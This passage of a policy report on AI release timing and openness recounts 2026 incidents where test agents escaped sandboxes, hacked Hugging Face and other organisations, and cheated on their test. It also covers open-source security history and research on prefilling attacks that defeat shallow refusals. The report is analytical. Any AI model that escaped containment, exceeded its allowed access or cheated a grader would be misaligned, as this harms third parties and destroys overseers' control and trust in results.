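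A sensible compromise is to divide the burden of proof. People who ask for a delay should say what they expect to learn or fix, and by when, since a delay without a stated purpose and deadline is likely to resemble the last row of the table. Developers who want to release should show what their tests could have detected and how quickly they could withdraw the system. AI Frontiers allows for part of this, saying that governments could, if necessary, require developers to get outside evaluations before release and to document how they weighed the foreseeable risks.

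The harder disagreement is over what to do when the evaluations are inconclusive. A developer that hosts a model and monitors it well can often go ahead in small steps, because early mistakes are easy to reverse. It should have much stronger evidence before publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, because it can't take them back.

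## What holding back a release does not prevent

In the two-period example, a developer that waits gives up some benefits but suffers no harm. This relies on premise A5, which assumes that the system does no damage before release and that nobody else releases one like it. In July 2026 an unreleased model showed that the first assumption can fail.

### The breach of Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main one as a research model for internal use only, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also tested. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers set up to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other.

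On 8 July agents got past these controls and onto the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's live systems. By 19 July they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

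METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 of them joined the attack.

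The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for help with their test, though nobody had told them to attack it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

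OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the later security response did not learn how significant this was.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the cyber tests, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
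- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it. The tests resumed two days later, and by the day after that agents were back on the internet.
- On 19 July another alert led to the investigation that uncovered the attack, six days after the main breach had ended.

Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

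Most of this history comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore covers what the agents did during the attack, but not why OpenAI missed or failed to act on the warnings in May and June.

### Breaches at other developers

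Other companies then found similar cases. After reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

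Meta said in August that its Muse model had broken into another company when a misconfigured test left it connected to the internet. In September Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, and it disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Four developers have now been affected, so poor management at OpenAI isn't a sufficient explanation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

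### Caution before release

All of these breaches happened during tests, and A1 recommends more testing. Anthropic's review found one breached organisation for every 47,000 runs. A 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-million fault requires 3 million tests, which at that rate would breach about 64 organisations. This estimate is crude, because a developer can fix a misconfigured test and prevent similar breaches. But testing a capable agent involves using it, so more testing creates more opportunities for harm.

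GPT-5.6 Sol also ran with fewer safeguards in OpenAI's own tests than in its public products, because testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public systems would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. Without those safeguards, the tests relied on the isolation of the test machines to contain the agents, and that isolation failed.

Delaying release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI never planned to release the main model. But withholding the research model's weights let OpenAI quarantine them after the breach. The damage was also limited, and many more people might have misused the model if they could have downloaded it. Developers should therefore apply the precautions of a staged release earlier, from the time a model in training can act on a computer. They could begin with a few agents, add more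 only after checking what those did, and stop the run when an alert goes off. Had OpenAI stopped its tests on 27 June and found out what the agents were doing, it would have had two weeks to prevent the breach.

### Pauses in training and internal use

OpenAI's first pauses were short. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

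On 20 September, an agent in training got past restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The pause covered both training and internal use, neither of which is stopped by delaying a release. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

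Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks companies must slow down enough to proceed safely. The measures are narrower than headlines about a delayed model may suggest.

| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller internal research and the sale of existing models |
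| 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier | Using it for research to make later models more capable | Using it for security, alignment and safety work, once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use |
| Hold on general release | General release of some new advanced models | Other releases, including updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November |

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training before the model practises particular tasks, until January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted time to protect its weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News reports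 in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if its safety work isn't good enough by January.

The 14-day wait addresses a danger that starts as soon as training ends. If a new model immediately helps build the next one, its faults may affect its successor before researchers understand them. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. But a wait of either length would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The agents' behaviour first appeared in May, during training, and the breach took place during safety tests, which a company could reasonably count as exempt from the wait.

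Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the whole announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that this makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences.

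Outside evaluators working inside the company could check such claims. Anthropic has begun to let evaluators in, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, a year with six weeks of no progress still produces as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The delay gives Anthropic more time for safety work on one model, but it doesn't slow the company to its 2025 pace.

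### The unilateralist's curse

The other half of A5 is that rivals do not release a similar system when one developer holds back. They might do so for reasons other than greed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any one of several people can act alone in a way that affects everyone. Even if all of them mean well, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act.

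Suppose ten developers each have a system that would be harmful to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases is 65%. That chance is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty. To reduce it to 10% for ten developers, each developer's chance of error would have to be about 1%.

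If one of the ten companies never makes this mistake, the chance of a release falls only from 65% to 61%. A modest standard that halves the chance of error at all ten would lower it from 65% to 40%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position rely less on their own judgement and more on the group's. They can discuss the decision, defer to a majority, or treat other people's restraint as evidence. For example, suppose a developer initially thinks its system is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and its tests are right 90% of the time. After a result of "safe", the odds are 9 to 1 that the system is harmless. If the developer then learns that two rivals got "unsafe" from equally accurate, independent tests of the same kind of system, each of those results divides the odds by 9, which makes them 9 to 1 that the system is harmful.

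In practice a rival's silence is weaker evidence than that, because the rival may not have finished its model. The figure of 65% is also too high if developers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they use similar tests and read the same research. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 10%, however many developers there were. The curse matters most for published weights, since a developer can withdraw a closed model it released by mistake.

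### How far behind open-weight models are

Even if a company holds back a model, others may later reach the same ability and publish it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber abilities. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

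UK AISI measures how many months an open-weight model is behind closed models by finding a closed model with matching results and comparing their release dates. One of the two kinds of test it used was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, which ranged from beginner to expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

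The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. The one UK AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. The networks had no active defenders, so none of the results show how a model would do against a well-protected company.

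CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested GLM-5.2 separately and got a similar result. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model's cyber abilities are close to those of Opus 4.6, and its overall abilities are close to those of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. CAISI combined results from many tests using a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty.

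The lag depends heavily on what is tested. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. But on an unpublished CAISI programming test, which models could not have seen in training, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

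This is a reason for caution about Epoch AI's shorter, general figure. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index combining many benchmarks to estimate that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. The estimate covers general ability, so it can't replace a measurement of the dangerous ability in question.

All these figures describe past lags, because no one can measure a lag until an open-weight model has caught up. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November. In June, the best open-weight model was still far behind.

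### What a few months are worth

Even so, one can still argue that a few months are useful. In the simple model of patching, a company that fixes half of its remaining reported flaws every 90 days has 40% of them still open after four months and 10% after ten. For volunteer projects at the slower pace estimated earlier, half every 227 days, the shares are 69% and 40%. A shorter lag therefore leaves many more flaws open, but even four months lets a well-staffed company fix most of the flaws it knows about. Defenders get this benefit only if they can use the new ability during those months, and it ends early if a closed rival releases something similar without effective safeguards.

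Holding a model back might also lengthen the lag, because other developers can train on a released model's answers and may catch up more slowly without them. The delay would then keep the ability out of circulation for longer than the measured lag suggests. The measurements don't separate this effect from the time rivals need to make progress on their own.

Rivals with closed models can be much closer than those with open-weight models. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He uses this to show that a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice, but it also means that one company can gain little time by waiting. While Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. In CAISI's tests,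 with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking challenges and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. The public version of GPT-5.5 had its safeguards on. Mythos Preview was also clearly better at building attacks on Chrome's software, so the restriction still kept some ability from the public.

### What one company's restraint changes

In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei says Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was and didn't want to start a race. This was just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture.

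Delaying Claude's release gave Anthropic more time to study the model, but it didn't prevent the AI race, which began when ChatGPT became a success. At best it postponed the race by the few months between when Anthropic could have released Claude and when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By giving up the chance to be first, Anthropic also lost some of the money and influence it might have used to promote caution later.

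Amodei responds that restraint also spreads by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He says other companies adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic publishing its responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. He also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. He admits that a company's example has more influence when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead also push its rivals to go faster, and he considers its safety practices still inadequate.

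The response to Amodei's September essay shows that outside evaluation spreads more easily than a slowdown, because admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than letting a competitor get ahead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and that OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

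Amodei says voluntary commitments aren't enough, because one company's failure could endanger the public even if most others behave well. This resembles the reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse, and it supports his call for rules that bind every leading developer. But a US law would bind OpenAI and Anthropic more easily than Z.ai. If it slowed only American companies, open-weight developers abroad would catch up faster and defenders would have less time with each new ability. Amodei therefore wants to combine the law with export controls on advanced chips. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also wants limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres.

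## Whether public scrutiny has made software safer

The argument for openness begins with premise B1, that more independent examiners find more faults. Its supporters often point to open-source software. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has cited the operating system Linux in arguing that open models are safer than closed ones, though Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma doubt in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that the comparison fully holds. Programmers have been publishing their code for decades, so B1 can be checked against a much longer record in software than in AI.

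### Many eyes and secret designs

The best-known version of B1 comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who studied how volunteers were building Linux in the 1990s. In *Release Early, Release Often* he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. His more careful formal version is that if enough people test a program and help develop it, they will quickly identify almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

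Raymond argues that people use a program in different ways and know different tools, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. He adds that they can search at the same time without much coordination. Torvalds said, as a correction, that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is harder.

Linus's law applies only to programs that many people test, and it fits crashes better than security flaws. Users who run every new release will notice a crash and report it, but a security flaw may not affect anyone until an attacker uses it. Raymond's main evidence was that Linux had not collapsed under the weight of undiscovered bugs, but a program can run reliably for years with serious security flaws in it.

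In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works, and to make its security depend only on the key. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but it may need years to replace a cipher system. A company can follow this advice without publishing anything. Kerckhoffs did not claim that people will study a published design, or that publishing a weak design makes it strong.

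Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* describes the special processors that banks used to protect the PINs of cash cards. For about 20 years, hardly anyone outside the payment industry took an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Some of the manuals had been online all along, so both secrecy and lack of interest had protected the processors.

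### Anderson's symmetry argument

Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under standard assumptions about reliability, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

1. As in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, the rate at which further flaws appear after t hours of testing and repair is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code.
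2. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code and the attackers don't, attackers find flaws at a rate of only K/(λt), and secrecy has made the system λ times safer.
3. If the testers had to work without the code as well, their t hours achieved only as much as t/λ hours with it. An attacker who had the code would now find flaws at a rate of λK/t.
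4. The attacker doesn't have it and is λ times slower, which brings the rate back to K/t. This is the same as for an open system, where both sides had the code throughout.

For example, if λ is 5, K is 1, and testers spend 10,000 hours on each system, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw in the open system. In the closed system, the testers' 10,000 hours without the code are equivalent to 2,000 hours with it, so an attacker who had the code would need about 2,000 hours to find a flaw. An attacker without the code needs five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

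Anderson argues that outsiders soon do most of the testing of a company's software. He says this in reply to the objection that step 2 applies, and secrecy wins, because the company's own staff can read the code. If λ is 5, 50 employees testing for six months achieve as much as 1,500 months of testing without the code. If 30,000 outside testers worked as hard as the employees, they could match that in a day and a half. If each did a hundredth as much, they would need five months. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

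The argument assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson didn't think real systems met these assumptions. He wanted people debating open and closed systems to focus on how real systems depart from those assumptions.

### What breaks the symmetry

Some of these departures favour open systems. Programmers may write more carefully when they know strangers will read their code, which lowers K. Users of an open system may also report problems more often and more usefully, whereas companies sometimes keep quiet about flaws to protect their reputations. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

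Other arguments favour closed systems. When someone publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can read the Linux code to see whether it would work there, while trying it on Windows takes much more effort. Public source code also makes it easier to see which parts are new, and new code has the most bugs. Volunteers tend to fix what annoys them, so they may never look closely at the smartcard drivers that a hostile government would study. A company can pay people to do boring work, and may find them easier to coordinate than volunteers.

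Attackers have a further advantage in both kinds of system when flaws are numerous and hard to find, and extra reviewers do very little to reduce it. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one and can expect to find it in 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker found. If publishing the code brings in ten times as much defensive work, that chance rises to about 1%.

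Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, went further. He argued that if attackers are unlikely to discover the same flaws as defenders, publishing and fixing a flaw may do net harm, because the announcement tells attackers how to attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Andy Ozment disagreed. He studied OpenBSD, found that different people's discoveries of flaws were related, and argued for disclosure.

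Anderson also roughly compared Windows and Linux. Each had about fifty reported flaws a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and should therefore have had much more testing. He inferred that better code or more effective testing had helped Linux compensate for having fewer users. The inference is shaky because the number of reported flaws also depends on how many people look for them and how hard they look.

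### Open and closed products compared

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) more systematically compared 17 widely used products, eight open source and nine closed. Schryen chose products with similar functions, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. He took their published flaws and severity scores from the US government's vulnerability database and checked which flaws had a patch by the end of February 2009.

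| Median across products | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical severity, from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws rated highly severe | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| Share of flaws without a patch | 17.6% | 30.4% |

The open products did better on all three measures, but neither difference in severity was statistically significant. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open. Microsoft had left 4% of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched and 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7, which is almost the whole range for patching. The worst open product was the Apache web server, with 26% of its flaws unpatched, so openness may at least help to prevent severe neglect.

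Schryen found no difference between open and closed software large enough to stand out from the differences between vendors. But he compared only 17 products, so a fairly large difference could easily have failed to reach significance, and his results are weak evidence that the two kinds of software are equally safe. They also cover only published flaws, and the maker of a closed product can repair a flaw without telling anyone.

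### How long flaws survive in public code

If public scrutiny works well, flaws should not last long in code that anyone can read. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 flaws in 11 open projects. They used each project's public history of code changes to date each repair and estimate when the faulty code was added. They checked their method against 1,171 flaws whose origins people had already traced.

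The average flaw lasted about four years. The average was about two years in Chromium, the open code behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, an encryption library. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so with an average of four years, about half of all flaws last longer than 2.8 years and about 8% last longer than ten. The study could include only flaws that had been found, so these figures don't cover those still hidden.

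Openness can't explain why flaws last so much longer in OpenSSL than in Chromium, since all 11 projects were open. Google pays people to look for flaws in Chromium, which might explain the gap. But flaws also tend to last longer in projects with older code, so age may account for part of it.

A newer study, *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025), covers many more projects, using 31,267 reports of flaws in 14,675 open-source packages from 2017 to January 2025. The average time between the first release with a flaw and the first release without it rose from 1,056 to 1,956 days. Having more contributors did not necessarily shorten this time. Akhavani and colleagues see a possible decline in security, but the increase could also mean that people have begun to find older flaws, and fixing those raises the average while making the software safer.

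Having more developers can also add flaws. *Secure open source collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) compared the known flaws in the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 with the records of who had changed each file. According to *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022), the main result was that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a flaw as files changed by fewer.

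The extra developers didn't necessarily cause those flaws. Programmers probably change large, complicated and heavily used files most often, and such files would contain more flaws anyway. People may also search those files more thoroughly for flaws. Meneely and Williams also counted people who change code, while much of the case for many eyes concerns people who only read or test it. A project can let everyone read its code but allow very few people to change it.

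### Heartbleed

OpenSSL's best-known flaw shows how little attention important public code can get. Many websites use this software library to protect passwords and card numbers. In March 2012 a new version added a "heartbeat", which lets one computer check that a connection still works by sending another a short message and asking for it back. The sender also states the message's length, but OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, claim that it was about 64,000 bytes long, and get back whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the secret key that proves the website's identity.

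The programmer who introduced the Heartbleed flaw missed the mistake, and so did the OpenSSL developer who reviewed the code. The faulty code was public for more than two years before OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April 2014. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. Heartbleed was still found quickly by OpenSSL's standards. If the lifetimes of OpenSSL's flaws follow an exponential distribution with an average of seven years, more than 70% of them last longer than Heartbleed did.

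Few people were in a position to find the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies depended on it. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, later said of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking," in a speech reported in Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015). Schneier on Security's *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020) likewise distinguishes code that people can evaluate from code that someone has evaluated.

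Two teams eventually found the flaw independently, at almost the same time. Neel Mehta of Google found it while reading the code, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it while improving an automated testing tool. Public code therefore helped at least Mehta, but a tool like Codenomicon's can also test closed software. The double discovery is weak evidence against Rescorla's assumption that people rarely find the same flaw twice.

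After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation raised money from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others for neglected open-source projects, which let OpenSSL pay more developers. Google and the OpenBSD developers each started their own version of the library. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) notes that OpenSSL suddenly got more attention in 2014, which may partly explain why people found more flaws in it. That is what B1 predicts, but the code had been public for well over a decade by then, and examiners came when Heartbleed made the project famous and companies started paying for the work.

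### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was an accident. Ten years later, somebody used the openness of another project to insert a flaw deliberately.

xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing files that most versions of Linux include. For years, one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send in useful improvements. The next year, several accounts that nobody has traced to real people complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept another maintainer. Jia Tan gradually gained the power to change the code and publish new versions.

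In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils containing a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it interfered with the program that handles remote logins, letting anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine. Jia Tan had disguised the malicious code as test data, which other programmers had little reason to examine. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where people normally review changes, so a volunteer who had read every line of program code in the repository would have missed the backdoor.

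Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL database developer, found the backdoor by accident. While measuring his computer's performance, he noticed that logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious version came out. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

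Openness helped both Jia Tan, who put a backdoor in xz, and Andres Freund, who found it. Jia Tan needed a project that would accept a stranger's work and eventually trust the stranger with its releases. Freund could download the code, compare it with the packaged release and warn everyone without asking permission. If xz had been a closed product, he could still have noticed that logins were slow and reported it, but his report might have gone to Jia Tan.

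The discovery also depended on luck, since Freund might never have investigated a backdoor that ran faster. Nobody knows how many similar attempts have succeeded. Cruder attempts are common. Deliberately malicious packages account for 49% of the reports that Akhavani and colleagues collected from NPM, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and 14% of those from its Python counterpart.

Closed software is also vulnerable to this kind of attack. In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds. Thousands of customers installed the updates, and the backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months, until the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own systems. The xz backdoor was found sooner, but that is only slight evidence for openness, because these are just two cases and the attackers differed in skill and aims. The Orion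 attack does count against the idea that keeping code private protects it from attackers.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Torvalds's view that finding flaws is harder than fixing them agrees with most of the measurements. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, estimated in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that a flaw typically goes undetected for about four years, but warned that its method probably overstates this time. Once someone identifies the flaw, maintainers typically release a fix within 4.4 weeks, according to ITPro's *GitHub*.

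*Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an earlier study of 3,094 flaws, 26.4% of which still had no patch 30 days after disclosure. Until a patch is released, attackers know about the flaw and users have no fix to install. Large projects aren't necessarily faster. *OSS Myths and Facts* (2024) found that Hadoop and httpd, which have unusually many developers, both took a median of about 87 days to fix a flaw. One flaw in httpd took 1,842 days, or just over five years.

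Project Glasswing's backlog suggests that, with AI tools, fixing flaws is becoming harder than finding them. If so, having more people examine the code will add to the flaws waiting to be fixed unless some of those people also write patches.

The record for ordinary software therefore supports a weaker premise than B1's supporters usually have in mind. Skilled people who spend time examining code find faults that its developers missed, and publishing the code lets them do so without the owner's consent. But publication doesn't supply the people, their time or the repairs, and OpenSSL got more of all three only when companies that relied on it began to pay.

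## What outsiders can learn and fix in an open model

Premise B2 is that outside scrutiny works for AI models as well as for ordinary software, and that the problems people find get fixed. Anyone can download an open-weight model, as they can OpenSSL, but its weights are much harder to examine than source code.

### Why weights are not like source code

A short addition to OpenSSL's code fixed the Heartbleed bug once someone had found it. A model has no faulty line to find or correct. Reading the 32 billion weights of the larger Olmo 3 model at one per second would take about 1,000 years, and the reader still couldn't say how the model would answer a question about drug dosages, because each answer depends on a huge number of weights acting together.

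Examiners therefore experiment on a model instead of reading it. They ask it questions, record the numbers it computes as it answers, or change some of its weights and see what happens. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which methods each kind of access allows.

| What the examiner has | What the examiner can do |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Run sets of test questions, write attacks by hand, search automatically for prompts that cause bad answers |
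| The probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Use those probabilities to guide the search |
| The weights | Study the model's inner workings, run stronger attacks, fine-tune the model |
| The training data, code and internal documents | Check the developer's data and methods, trace a fault to its source |

Repairs to a model are also harder to check than repairs to source code, where anyone can compare the old and new versions and see the few lines that changed. Retraining a model may slightly change most of its numbers, and comparing the two files doesn't show which behaviours changed, so examiners have to test the new model again.

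The corrected model also has to reach the people using the old one. Many programs update themselves, but downloaded weights stay the same until their owner replaces them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update from everyone within days, but it could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Many people also use versions that someone else has modified. These can inherit a fault from the original, and whoever made each one would have to repeat the modification on the corrected model.

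The permanence of a downloaded copy does have one advantage for researchers, who can repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same model years later. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that researchers benefit from studying older models, but that these often become unavailable after newer ones come out.

### Why trained refusals are shallow

Access to model weights helped researchers explain why models are so easily talked out of their refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares small versions of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with their base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests.

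Researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, and it produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When they began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model therefore behaved almost as well as a safety-trained one, as long as its answer started with a refusal.

The researchers then compared the probabilities that the base and finished models assigned to each token in a set of harmful answers. These differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so the safety training had mostly changed how the models began their answers. When given the start of a harmful answer, the finished models often continued it, and their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

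Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. When people write example refusals, they refuse from the first word, and it would be unnatural to write an answer that starts helping with a crime and then stops. When the researchers added examples of such answers, the model became harder to trick in several common ways.

Others have built on the finding. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's internal state shows more clearly that it is harmful, and uses that signal to stop the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a new order of training on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, the new order suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

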